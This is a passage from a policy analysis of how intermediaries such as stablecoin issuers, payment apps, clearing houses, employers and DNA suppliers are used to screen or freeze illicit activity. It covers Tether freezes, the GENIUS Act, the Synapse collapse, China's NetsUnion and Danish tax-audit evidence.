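A stablecoin is a smart contract containing a list of addresses and their balances. To pay someone, a holder signs a request with their key, and the contract changes the two balances. The developers of Tornado Cash gave up control of their contract, but Tether and Circle kept the power to add addresses to a deny-list inside theirs. Once an address is on the deny-list, the contract rejects any transfer to or from it. The owner still has the key and can see the balance, but cannot move it. The issuer may also be able to destroy ("burn") the tokens and create the same number for someone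 else, for instance when a court orders confiscation. The issuer doesn't need to know the owner's name to do any of this.

The issuer's power comes from controlling the asset rather than handling the transaction. Proposals to put duties on companies that sell AI chips are based on the same idea.

Tether had frozen more than $4.4 billion by April 2026, including more than $2.1 billion in cases with American authorities, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). Two months earlier the total was $4.2 billion, or about 2.3 percent of all USDT, according to Islam's *Tether Freezes US$4.2B in USDT as Crime Crackdown Grows* (2026). That percentage compares several years of freezes with the tokens in circulation at one time, so it does not measure how much criminal money Tether caught.

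An outside count is lower than Tether's. The analytics company Elliptic found that issuers had blacklisted about 5,700 wallets by the end of 2025, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. Whale Alert's *Tether froze $4.2B in USDT over 3 years* (2026) puts the amount in those wallets at about $2.5 billion. Tether's total may include tokens it later released or destroyed.

Even Tether's figure is small compared with estimates of illicit transactions. Chainalysis estimated illicit cryptocurrency volume at $154 billion in 2025 and attributed 84 percent of it, about $129 billion, to stablecoins. The total Tether had frozen by April 2026 equals about 3 percent of that one year's volume. The share of criminal money frozen could be higher, because a volume figure can count the same token each time it moves.

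The 84 percent figure is the stablecoin share of the illicit payments that Chainalysis identified. FATF repeats it in its summary of the March report and adds that the transactions often involved self-custody wallets, but the figure does not measure how many did. FATF still cannot say definitively how much direct transfer activity there is.

The figure suggests that the threat of a freeze has not deterred many criminals. Stablecoins made up only about 30 percent of all cryptocurrency volume on public ledgers in 2025, by another company's count, so criminals seem to favor tokens that a company can freeze. A steady price and plenty of buyers probably matter more to them than a fairly small risk of losing the money.

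### Allow-lists

An issuer can instead let only approved addresses hold its token. The contract then rejects any transfer involving an address that is not on this allow-list. Someone has to identify the owner before an address goes on the list, so this restores customer screening even for direct payments.

A Swiss financial institution plans to do this through a subsidiary, which will issue a stablecoin pegged to the Swiss franc. People will be able to hold the token in self-custody if a Swiss bank, a crypto service provider, or a foreign bank under similar rules has verified them. The contract will let them pay any other verified wallet directly. They will control their own money but will not be anonymous, and a thief will be able to send stolen tokens only to verified wallets.

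Allow-lists would come closest to replacing the missing intermediary, but issuers use deny-lists more often. FATF warns that allow-lists may drive away people who want privacy, and an issuer whose token works only among approved users has a smaller market than Tether. Hong Kong's regulator accepts allow-lists from new issuers at the start, but asks how they would manage the added risk if they grow or open the token to more people. Nobody has yet shown that a token with hundreds of millions of users can keep a strict allow-list.

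### The freeze duty in the GENIUS Act

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025), which takes effect on January 18, 2027, requires issuers of payment stablecoins in the United States to be able to freeze the tokens. It treats approved issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act, with much the same duties as banks. They must be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break the law, and they may issue tokens only if they can and will obey any "lawful order" to freeze, seize or burn tokens. Such an order must be final, come from a court or an authorized federal agency, specify the tokens or accounts "with reasonable particularity," and be open to review or appeal.

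Congress exempted direct transfers between two individuals for their own lawful purposes, and transactions through self-custody wallets, from the act's limits on who may issue and sell stablecoins. The exemption covers only those limits, so an issuer must still obey an order to freeze tokens in a private wallet. Americans may therefore pay each other in stablecoins without anyone screening the payment, but a court can still have the tokens frozen afterward.

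Congress regulated foreign stablecoin issuers through the exchanges. An exchange may not offer a foreign stablecoin to Americans unless the issuer can and will obey lawful orders. This condition applies to Tether, which is based in El Salvador. Under a Treasury proposal of August 2026, exchanges could rely on a foreign issuer's word only after reasonable checks, according to PwC's *Treasury stablecoin proposal and FinCEN beneficial ownership rule* (2026). PwC expects that exchanges will have to confirm that the issuer can block a wallet on demand. If the Treasury adopts the proposal unchanged, these sales rules will take effect in July 2028.

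The remaining details depend on how regulators treat the secondary market, meaning all transfers of a token after the issuer sells it to the first buyer. In April 2026 FinCEN and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) proposed rules for stablecoin issuers. They note in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) that many issuers deal directly with only a few larger companies, often exchanges, which pass the tokens on to everyone else. An issuer that screened only its own customers would therefore know very few of the people who use its token.

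The proposal would require issuers to be able to freeze tokens in the secondary market but would let them choose how (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Issuers would not have to monitor secondary-market transfers or file suspicious-activity reports about them, according to the law firm Sidley. In June, FinCEN and the banking agencies also proposed limiting identity checks to an issuer's direct customers, and preliminarily rejected a "global" duty to check everyone as unfeasible (Sanneh, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its own final rule in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

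Under these proposals, an issuer would be what Kraakman calls a bouncer in the secondary market, but not a whistleblower. It would block the wallets that officials name, but someone else would have to identify those wallets first.

### Mistakes and appeals

A freeze can leave someone without their savings before anyone has accused them of a crime. Tether often acts on requests from investigators before formal proceedings begin, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* by the law firm EMM Legal. It also freezes some wallets based on ledger analysis alone, without a police request. The GENIUS Act's right to review applies to lawful orders, so it offers little to someone whose tokens an issuer freezes on its own initiative.

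Issuers may also give little explanation for a freeze. In April 2026 Tether froze $344 million at two addresses, citing only information from American authorities about "unlawful conduct" that it did not specify, as the pseudonymous reporter yyctrader notes in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. Secrecy can protect an investigation, but it also makes a freeze hard to contest. Most holders bought their tokens from an exchange or another person, so they have no account with the issuer where they could complain.

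Some freezes affect people who did nothing wrong. In October 2026, Tether and Circle froze about $2.3 billion within hours of a hack at the exchange Binance, more than half as much as Tether had frozen in total by April. Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that hackers did not own all of the frozen wallets. Stolen tokens look like any others, so a shopkeeper or trader can accept them without knowing they were stolen.

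Issuers and exchanges have to decide how far along a chain of payments to keep treating wallets as suspicious. In a case from Singapore that FATF presents as a success, a licensed payment company found that two wallets it held had received $6.15 million in USDT from an outside wallet. That wallet had received $200,000 from another wallet with links to terrorism financing, and the issuer had blacklisted it. The $200,000 equaled only about 3 percent of the $6.15 million. The outside wallet's owner may well have been a terrorist financier, but an exchange with many customers could also receive $200,000 from a criminal and later pay millions to other people.

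The Blockchain Association, an industry group, wants legal protection for issuers that temporarily freeze tokens in good faith. This would let issuers act faster after a theft, but it could also leave holders whose tokens were wrongly frozen with nobody to sue. The association also argues that issuers do not act as intermediaries in direct transfers, because the contract runs automatically. That is true of an ordinary payment, but an issuer that can add any address to a deny-list keeps some control over every payment.

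A hearing before every freeze would give thieves time to move the tokens. A short freeze followed by a prompt hearing would answer much of the objection to freezing first, provided the issuer explained its reasons and the owner could realistically challenge them.

### Following money on the ledger

Investigators can follow a payment on a public ledger even if no company screened it. They start from a known address, such as the victim's, and trace each transfer onward. Analytics companies sell software that groups addresses likely to have the same owner and labels those that belong to exchanges. When the money reaches an exchange, investigators can ask the exchange for the customer's name. If the money is in a stablecoin, they can ask the issuer to freeze it before it gets there.

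Thieves try to make money hard to trace by spreading it over thousands of new addresses, sending it through mixers, or moving it to another ledger through a service called a bridge. Payments between two customers of the same exchange usually appear only in the exchange's own books. FATF warns that tracing software has trouble detecting sophisticated concealment, and that vendors' products differ in method and ability. The software also produces probable links, which take training to interpret.

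The theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 tested these controls. Hackers took about $1.46 billion, mostly in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Within days, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves used mixers, bridges and more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets, which FATF thinks was probably meant to complicate tracing.

Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that 68.57 percent of the stolen money was still traceable, 27.59 percent had "gone dark," and 3.84 percent, roughly $55 million, was frozen. A freeze does not by itself return money to its owner. Companies could stop almost none of the money that investigators could still trace. No issuer can freeze ether, and the thieves avoided exchanges that would cooperate.

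By contrast, institutions froze half of the stolen money reported to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. The comparison is rough, because few of those cases involved professional hackers working for a state. But the people tracing Bybit's ether often knew where it was and had no institution they could ask to freeze it.

### Tokens without a freeze, and spending without cashing out

Freezes give sanctioned users a reason to switch tokens. In mid-2025 Tether froze USDT at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. FATF notes that this may push sanctioned Iranians toward DAI, a stablecoin without a freeze function, but does not measure how many have switched. DAI is largely backed by other cryptocurrencies, and stablecoins of that kind accounted for only about 3 percent of stablecoin activity in 2025, so anyone moving billions through them would find fewer buyers and attract more notice.

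The GENIUS Act would not close this route. It covers only tokens whose issuer must redeem them for a fixed amount of money, and programs can create stablecoins without any such promise. Users can also wrap an ordinary stablecoin by locking it in a bridge, after which a program on another ledger gives them a new token that represents it. The original issuer can freeze the stablecoins in the bridge, which would affect everyone who uses the bridge, but it may be unable to freeze one person's wrapped tokens.

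Controls at exchanges would weaken most if people could spend cryptocurrency without cashing out. A group of governments that monitors sanctions found that North Korea's main arms-trading bureau had been trying since at least 2023 to pay for banned goods in stablecoins. North Korean entities used the stablecoin USDT in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper. The tokens can still be traced, but if nobody cashes out, investigators may never reach a company that knows a customer's name.

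An issuer could still freeze that USDT. Thieves who steal ether often convert it into stablecoins because the brokers who cash them out demand stablecoins, which gives the issuer a chance to freeze the funds. But if merchants took ether or DAI directly, the thieves could skip the conversion and never hold a token that anyone could freeze.

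## What happened when payments moved from banks to other companies?

Like a bank, a payment app such as PayPal or Alipay holds a customer's balance and moves money when the customer asks. As people began to pay through apps, payments moved to companies that the rules for banks did not cover. Payments still went through a provider, so governments could find the new companies, license them and give them duties. The United States, Europe and China all did so, though at very different speeds. Supervisors later found that many of the licensed companies screened their customers poorly.

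In 2021, 46.4 percent of American households were using non-bank online payment services, according to a survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC cites the survey in a proposed rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024). Most of these households kept their bank accounts, so banks still saw money enter and leave the apps, but often not who paid whom inside them.

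### PayPal and the American licenses

PayPal began letting people send money by email in late 1999. When a buyer paid a seller $50 out of a PayPal balance, PayPal lowered the buyer's balance in its own database and raised the seller's. The buyer's bank had a record of money going into PayPal and the seller's bank had a record of money coming out, but only PayPal could connect the two.

Regulators first had to decide what kind of company PayPal was. In February 2002 Louisiana ordered it to stop serving the state's residents until it had a license, and New York's banking department told PayPal that it was running an illegal bank. In March the FDIC concluded that PayPal was not a bank under federal law. New York agreed in June that PayPal was not a bank and told it to apply for a license as a money transmitter, the category for firms that send money for customers. Nearly every state licenses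 money transmitters, and usually requires them to post a bond, hold safe assets to back customers' balances and submit to examinations.

Federal money-laundering rules took effect at about the same time. FinCEN had defined money transmitters as a regulated category in August 1999 and required them to register by the end of 2001. They had to report suspicious activity from January 2002 and run full anti-money-laundering programs from that July. The gap lasted less than three years because the American rules apply to anyone who moves money for other people, whatever the type of company, so officials could fit PayPal into an existing category without waiting for a new law.

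A license did not guarantee good screening. In 2003 PayPal paid $10 million to settle federal allegations that it had knowingly handled the proceeds of illegal online gambling. In January 2025, 48 state regulators fined Block, the owner of Cash App, $80 million for weaknesses in its money-laundering controls. By then Cash App, which opened in 2013, had tens of millions of users.

### Synapse, the company between the apps and the banks

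Many newer apps never held customers' money. They offered accounts provided by a partner bank, and a third company's software connected the app to the bank. The money sat in an insured bank with full anti-money-laundering duties, so this looked safer than PayPal's model, but a company other than the bank could keep the customer records.

Synapse Financial Technologies, a California company, was one of these firms in the middle. At one point it served about 120 financial-technology companies and 2 million active users, according to PYMNTS's *Trustee Report Sheds New Light on Synapse Bankruptcy*. When a user asked an app to pay a bill, Synapse passed the instruction to a bank. The banks mostly held users' money in pooled accounts, each containing many people's deposits under one name. Synapse's ledger recorded how much belonged to each user.

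In 2023 Synapse began moving many users' money out of Evolve Bank & Trust, its original partner, and spreading it across other banks. The arrangement became hard to follow because one bank might hold a user's savings while Evolve processed the same user's card payments and a third bank, Lineage, sent their transfers. Synapse was responsible for tracking the money across all of them, according to the *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) filed in Synapse's bankruptcy. By September 2023 both Synapse and Evolve knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have, and each blamed the other.

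Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024. On May 11 Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed users' balances and transactions, and froze their accounts. Lineage also froze accounts. People who thought they had a bank account could not use their cards, receive their wages or pay rent, and some waited more than eight months for their money.

The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, to run the bankrupt company, Synapse. She had trouble even getting its records, according to her *Chapter 11 Trustee's Third Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024). She had heard that only two former engineers knew the master credentials for Synapse's cloud system, but both told her they had no access. Lineage offered to hire another former engineer at its own expense to help read the ledger.

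According to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*, the partner banks held about $219 million in May 2024 and eventually paid out most of it, but Synapse's ledger showed $65 million to $95 million more than they held. If the ledger was right, roughly a quarter of users' money was missing. McWilliams did not have the funds to find out where it had gone or whether the ledger was wrong.

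Synapse's collapse matters for customer screening because a bank that cannot tell who owns the money in a pooled account will also struggle to judge whether a payment is normal for the owner. The collapse was not itself a money-laundering case, and nothing in the CFPB's complaint suggests that criminals took the money. The FDIC lists regulatory compliance among the functions that banks have left to intermediaries. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to correct deficiencies in its anti-money-laundering controls and its management of fintech partners. The Fed said this action was independent of the Synapse bankruptcy.

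Synapse had been opening accounts for apps since 2014, but McWilliams noted that none of the three federal bank regulators directly regulated it. They supervised its partner banks, and securities regulators supervised its brokerage subsidiary, but no regulator focused mainly on the ledger.

In September 2024, four months after the freeze, the FDIC proposed a rule to fix the problem. Banks with such pooled accounts would have to keep records of each owner and balance in a standard electronic format. They could still pay another company to keep the records, but only if they had "direct, continuous, and unrestricted access" to them, even if that company went bankrupt. The records would also have to be reconciled regularly and checked independently, and a bank executive would have to certify compliance every year. The rule was meant mainly to help the FDIC pay deposit insurance quickly if a bank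 failed, but the same records would help banks watch for money laundering.

All five FDIC board members voted to put the proposal out for comment. One of them, Travis Hill, doubted whether the agency had the legal authority for it (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Hill became acting chairman in January 2025, and the FDIC had still not adopted the rule at the end of that year.

The CFPB's case against Synapse ended in September 2025 with a penalty of only $1, but that penalty let the bureau compensate Synapse's users from a fund of other companies' penalties, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* case page. The bureau set aside $46 million, according to EMARKETER's *Synapse meltdown comes closer to resolution with CFPB payout*. That would cover about half to three quarters of the shortfall, which the CFPB puts at $60 million to $90 million.

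### A rule for payment apps that lasted four months

The CFPB also tried to supervise the biggest payment apps directly. It could already sue them for breaking consumer law, but it had no general power to send examiners into them as it did with large banks. In November 2023 it proposed a rule that would let it examine companies handling more than 5 million consumer payments a year. The final rule, in November 2024, raised the threshold to 50 million and left out payments in cryptocurrency. By the bureau's count, these changes reduced the number of companies covered from about 17 to seven, which together handled more than 13 billion payments a year.

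The rule took effect on January 9, 2025. Congress repealed it through the same fast procedure it used that spring to repeal the tax rule for decentralized trading, and this repeal also bars a similar rule. The Senate voted 51 to 47 and the House 219 to 211, and President Trump signed the repeal on May 9.

Supporters of repeal argued that the states already supervised these companies and that the CFPB had not shown what harm a second set of examiners would prevent. The argument had some force, since the apps needed state licenses and had to follow FinCEN's rules either way. The CFPB's examiners would have looked mainly at fraud, privacy and account closures, so the repeal removed no money-laundering duty. But it left a few companies with national reach mainly to state regulators, and dozens of state agencies have to coordinate to act jointly, as they did against Block.

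### Direct access to the Federal Reserve

Even a licensed payment company usually needs a bank. American banks settle payments with each other through master accounts at the Federal Reserve, and a company without one has to send its payments through a bank that has one. The bank can ask questions about the company and drop it as a customer. If the company gets its own account at the Fed, its payments no longer have to go through that bank.

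Cryptocurrency and payment companies have wanted this access for years because it would make their payments cheaper and faster. The Fed applies its highest scrutiny to institutions with neither federal deposit insurance nor federal bank supervision. Only three institutions in that group received a master account between December 2022 and May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026). About half of the group's applicants withdrew or were refused.

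One of the unsuccessful applicants, the Wyoming cryptocurrency bank Custodia, sued. A federal appeals court held that the regional Reserve Banks may reject legally eligible applicants, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on November 16, 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The Reserve Banks can therefore still act as bouncers, in Kraakman's term.

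Meanwhile, the Fed has been designing a more limited account. It asked for ideas in December 2025 (Federal Reserve (2025)) and published a proposal on May 20, 2026 (Federal Reserve (2026)). Holders could use the "payment account" to settle payments, but they would earn no interest and could not borrow from the Fed, even for a few hours. The Fed would normally decide on an application within 90 days. Each holder's closing balance would have a limit based on its expected payments, and American Banker's *Fed advances 'skinny' payment accounts for nonbanks* gives the maximum as $1 billion.

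These limits mostly protect the Fed and other banks from losses. The proposal would add no new money-laundering duties, although the Reserve Banks could ask for the results of a company's money-laundering examinations, as Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Requests Comments on Proposal Detailing Payment Account* notes. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal because he thought its safeguards against money laundering and terrorist financing were too weak. His objection is serious because the Fed would not become a company's supervisor by giving it an account, and would depend on whichever state or federal agency had chartered the company.

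But the accounts would be open only to institutions that are already eligible, generally those with some form of bank charter. A payment app that had only state money-transmitter licenses would still need a partner bank. Companies can respond by seeking a charter, and in December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency conditionally approved trust-bank charters for five companies with cryptocurrency businesses, including the stablecoin issuer Circle. A company with both a charter and an account could make payments with fewer companies in between, but it would have a bank's duties itself.

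Small banks worry more about competition. More than two dozen of them wrote to the Fed to object to its proposed "skinny" accounts (Volkova 2026, *Community banks push back on Fed's 'skinny' account proposal*). Other critics want clearer plans for account holders that fail (Law360, *Fed's 'Skinny' Accounts Need Failure Safeguards, Critics Say*).

The Fed encouraged the Reserve Banks to pause decisions on the highest-scrutiny applicants while it works on the policy. Kraken, a cryptocurrency company, had already received a limited account in March 2026 as a 12-month pilot. The White House separately asked the Fed whether uninsured institutions and nonbank companies should have more direct access. The Fed had published no conclusions when the deadline passed on September 16, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026). Christopher Waller, the governor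 in charge of payments, has said the new accounts could be final before the end of 2026.

### Licenses first and inspections later in Europe

The European Union introduced licenses for non-bank payment companies unusually early. A 2000 directive created a license for issuers of electronic money, prepaid balances held on a card or in an online account. The first payment services directive, which countries had to apply from November 2009, added a license for payment institutions, companies that transfer money without taking deposits. A payment institution needed starting capital of between €20,000 and €125,000, compared with €5 million for a typical bank. It also had to keep customers' money separate from its own and show that it had controls against money laundering.

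A company with a license from one member state can serve customers in all the others. This "passport" made it cheap to expand, but it left customers in one country dependent on checks by a supervisor in another. PayPal used the system from the start. It obtained a British e-money license in 2004, then moved its European business to Luxembourg in 2007 and became a bank there.

In June 2023, more than 13 years after the payment-institution license began, the European Banking Authority published a review of how the sector handled money-laundering risk. It concluded that payment institutions' controls were often not good enough. It also found that national authorities applied different standards when they granted licenses, so a company with weak controls could choose its supervisor by applying where the standards were least strict, and then serve the whole EU.

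Lithuania had licensed many such companies, and in the same month the Bank of Lithuania revoked PayrNet's license for serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. PayrNet supplied payment accounts to other companies' apps, much as Synapse did, but unlike Synapse it had its own license, which its supervisor could revoke.

In a 2018 review of 13 e-money companies, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that most had effective controls against money laundering. In March 2023 it wrote to the chief executives of payment companies that many lacked sufficiently robust controls and that some posed an unacceptable risk to customers and to the integrity of the financial system. Both findings may have been right, because the 2018 sample was small and the industry had grown quickly since. The FCA also found that payment companies that failed between 2018 and mid-2023 were on average 65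 percent short of what they owed customers. It addressed this with stricter rules in May 2026.

The Bank of England had already opened its settlement accounts to non-bank payment companies in 2017. In April 2018, TransferWise (now Wise) became the first to use one to connect to Britain's instant-payment system. Applicants first had to satisfy the FCA about their controls, which tied access to supervision more closely than the American proposal would.

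In Europe, the rules covered the new companies almost from the beginning, but regulators were slow to check whether the companies followed them. A single law can add a company to the list of intermediaries, but supervising hundreds of small companies also requires trained inspectors.

### China puts a clearing house in the middle

Alipay began in 2004 as a way for strangers to trade on the shopping site Taobao, holding the buyer's money until the goods arrived. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, issued licensing rules in 2010 and granted the first licenses, including Alipay's, in May 2011, about seven years after Alipay started. WeChat Pay launched in 2013 inside China's dominant messaging app.

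The licenses left a gap in what the central bank could see. Alipay and WeChat Pay had connected directly to many banks and kept accounts at them. Suppose a buyer used Alipay to pay 100 yuan to a shop with a different bank. The buyer's bank moved 100 yuan from the buyer's account to Alipay's account at that bank, and the shop's bank moved 100 yuan from Alipay's account there to the shop's. No money passed between the two banks, so the payment never entered the national clearing system and the central bank saw almost nothing of it. Each bank saw only a transfer to or from Alipay, which had a record of the whole payment.

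In August 2017 the central bank ordered payment companies to end these direct connections. From June 30, 2018, every online payment that involved a bank account had to go through a new clearing house, NetsUnion. Alipay now had to send each payment instruction to NetsUnion, which passed it to the banks and recorded the payer, the payee and the amount. The central bank's affiliates held the largest block of NetsUnion's shares. Alipay and Tenpay, which operates WeChat Pay, each owned just under 10 percent.

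The central bank also took control of customers' balances. Payment companies had kept this money at commercial banks and earned interest on it, and a few smaller companies had misused it. From April 2017, payment companies had to place on average about 20 percent of the money in accounts under the central bank's control. The central bank raised this share in steps until it reached 100 percent in January 2019, when the balances totaled more than a trillion yuan.

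In Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's terms, the central bank created a capable intermediary where none had existed. The deadline came less than a year after the order, although Alipay had by then been operating for more than 13 years. The speed depended on conditions that other countries may lack. Two companies handled most mobile payments, both needed the central bank's license, and neither could realistically challenge the order in court.

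NetsUnion records payments but doesn't replace screening by the app. If one Alipay user pays another from a balance already held in Alipay, no bank account is involved, so the payment doesn't have to pass through NetsUnion. Alipay must still identify both people and watch for suspicious activity, which it did not always do well. In July 2023 Chinese regulators fined its parent, Ant Group, 7.12 billion yuan for violations that included breaches of anti-money-laundering rules, and the central bank fined Tenpay 2.99 billion yuan. Creating NetsUnion also gave a body under heavy state influence a record of a large share of the country's everyday purchases. Civil-liberties groups in the United States would fight any similar plan.

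### Does regulation push activity out of banks?

If heavy rules drive business away from banks, then adding duties to an intermediary helps push business to bypass it. The best-known attempt to measure this effect is a 2018 study of mortgages, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, by Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru. They found that the share of new American home loans made by "shadow banks", which they define as lenders that do not take deposits, rose from about 30 percent in 2007 to about 50 percent in 2015.

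Banks faced four new burdens in those years. They had to hold more capital, and stricter rules applied to the fees they earn for collecting loan payments. Many faced lawsuits over old mortgages, and some got a tougher supervisor when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. These burdens hit some banks harder than others, and banks lend in different places, so the economists could compare counties whose usual lenders had been hit hard with counties whose lenders had not. For each burden, banks pulled back more in the harder-hit counties, and non-bank lenders filled part of the gap.

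They estimated how much each cause contributed to the national growth, using a model in which banks and other lenders compete on price and convenience. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60 percent of the non-banks' growth and technology for about 30 percent. If the market-share figures are right, regulation caused roughly 12 of the 20 percentage points of growth. The county comparisons are stronger evidence than this split, because the burden of regulation in the model is inferred from changes in lending that the other factors don't explain. Anything else that discouraged banks from lending could therefore be included in the 60 percent.

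The result shows that regulation can move a large market within eight years, but it applies only partly to payments. Capital rules matter much more to a bank that makes 30-year loans than to one that passes $50 from a buyer to a seller. The four burdens in the study also did not include customer screening. FinCEN extended anti-money-laundering duties to non-bank mortgage lenders in 2012, halfway through the period, and their share kept growing. This suggests that lighter screening did not attract the business, though home buyers had little reason to avoid screening anyway.

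In mortgages, banks withdrew and borrowers went to whoever would still lend to them. In payments, customers may instead leave because they dislike the bank's questions, and those who dislike them most include the launderers the rules are meant to catch. A modest overall shift in payments could therefore weaken screening more than a shift of the same size in mortgages. Nobody has produced an estimate for payments comparable to the 60 percent for mortgages.

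The early history points more to convenience. PayPal grew because banks offered no easy way to pay a stranger on eBay, and Alipay because buyers on Taobao did not trust sellers. Similarly, Buchak and colleagues found that online mortgage lenders' customers paid interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher, apparently in return for a quicker and easier application.

Regulation has nevertheless shaped which banks the apps use. In 2010 Congress told the Fed to limit the fee that a large bank collects from a shop when a customer pays by debit card, and exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. An app that shares in this fee earns more per purchase if a small bank issues its cards. Evolve and Lineage both had assets well below $10 billion. The fee rule, which was unrelated to money laundering, gave apps a reason to place millions of customers with small banks, some of which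 had little experience of supervising such partners.

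## What happens when people do for themselves what a screened supplier used to do?

Governments could license the payment apps, but when people do the work themselves, as with self-custody, there is no company to license. This also happens outside finance. A worker who leaves a job to become self-employed no longer has an employer who reports their pay to the tax office, and a laboratory that buys a machine for making DNA can stop ordering from suppliers that screen their customers' orders. Economists have measured the effect on tax with unusual care. Governments are still deciding who should do the screening for DNA.

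### How an employer works for the tax office

Suppose a plumber earns $60,000 a year from a plumbing company. Every payday the company holds back income tax and sends it to the government. After the end of the year it files a form stating the plumber's total pay. If the plumber declares only $40,000, the IRS's computers can find the mismatch without an auditor. The plumber could hide wages only with the employer's help, and the employer has good reasons to refuse, because it deducts wages from its own taxable profit and risks penalties for filing a false form.

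The plumber then goes into business alone and repairs sinks for households. The plumber still owes tax on the income under the same law, but households don't withhold tax and don't have to report what they pay. Some outside records remain, because business customers must report larger payments and card processors report card sales. For everything else, the plumber keeps the books, works out the profit and declares it. In effect, the plumber now does the work that the employer's payroll office used to do for the state. The IRS can still audit the plumber, but in a typical year it audits well under 1 percent of individual returns.

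### The Danish audit experiment

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how much people hide from the tax authority with and without such a third party. They ran their experiment in Denmark, where employers, banks and others report so much that the tax authority sends most people a return with the main figures already filled in.

Tax offices usually audit returns that look suspicious, so ordinary audit results are a poor guide to how other filers behave. In an experiment, the Danish tax authority drew a representative sample of filers, thoroughly audited a random half, and left the other half unaudited. The sample had 42,784 people, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening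 them with an audit.

The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives an evasion rate of 0.3 percent for income that third parties reported and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income. So out of every 1,000 kroner they earned, Danes hid about 3 of the 950 that third parties reported and about 18 of the other 50. The overall evasion rate was roughly 2 percent, and close to nine-tenths of the hidden income came from the 5 percent that only taxpayers reported.

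According to the NBER, the economists concluded that the information available to the tax authority mattered more than any moral reluctance to cheat in keeping Denmark's overall evasion rate low. If honesty were the main reason, it would be hard to explain why people hid 37 percent of the income that nobody else had reported.

The experiment randomized audits and letters, but not whose income employers reported. The two evasion rates therefore describe well what auditors found, but the gap between them is not an experimental estimate of the effect of third-party reporting. People who work for themselves may be more willing to take risks, and some may have chosen self-employment partly because it makes income easier to hide. Business profit is also harder to calculate than a wage, so honest mistakes probably account for some of the 37 percent. Auditors also miss some cash income, which would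 make the true rate higher than the measured one.

Kleven and colleagues found that earlier audits and randomly assigned letters threatening an audit raised the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, as we would expect if third-party reporting had already removed most chances to cheat. The finding also means that a state without third-party reports can recover some of the lost tax by making detection more likely. But it then has to find and examine people one at a time, which is the work that employers were doing for it.

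### The American tax gap

American figures show a similar pattern. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* puts the gap for 2022 at almost $700 billion, including $514 billion of individual income tax. Taxpayers report wages and salaries with 99 percent accuracy, but the misreporting rate is about 55 percent for income with little or no outside reporting, including some income from sole proprietorships, farms, rents and royalties.

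The IRS states that people comply more when a third party reports their income, and more still when the payer also withholds tax. Withholding does more than reporting because the government receives the money before the taxpayer decides what to declare. The US Government Accountability Office finds that self-employed people account for the largest share of the tax the government loses when individuals underreport, and it wants the IRS to expand third-party reporting for them in particular.

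These are the agency's latest rates, but the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) bases them on what auditors found in returns for 2014 to 2016, and newer estimates are late. The 55 percent includes an estimate of income that IRS auditors missed, while the Danish rate counts only what auditors found, so the difference isn't evidence that self-employed Americans cheat more than Danes. The gap within each country is more informative. In both, people misreport 1 percent or less of the income that their employers report, and roughly a third to a half or more of the income that only they report.

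A third party improves reporting only if it has its own reasons to tell the truth. A family that pays a nanny in cash may be as willing as the nanny to leave the wages unreported. A large company with a payroll department, outside accountants and hundreds of employees would find it much harder to hide such an arrangement.

Congress has tried to find new third parties to report self-employed people's income. In 2021 it told payment apps and online marketplaces to report anyone who received more than $600 a year for goods and services. The companies already had the data, so this looked like an easy way to recover missing income records. But many people feared they would get tax forms for selling an old sofa at a loss, and the IRS postponed the change repeatedly. In July 2025 Congress restored the old threshold, under which an app has to report only people who receive more than $20,000 in more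 than 200 transactions. The IRS therefore still relies on a plumber who takes $15,000 a year through an app to report that income himself.

### Making DNA without ordering it

Biologists routinely need DNA with a particular sequence, and most order it from companies that make it. A few sequences could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so many suppliers screen their customers and compare each order with a list of sequences of concern. They can refuse an order that looks dangerous.

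A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering each sequence, so no supplier sees what the laboratory is making. The US government wrote in the Federal Register (2023) that these machines were increasingly common in laboratories and were changing the market for synthetic DNA.

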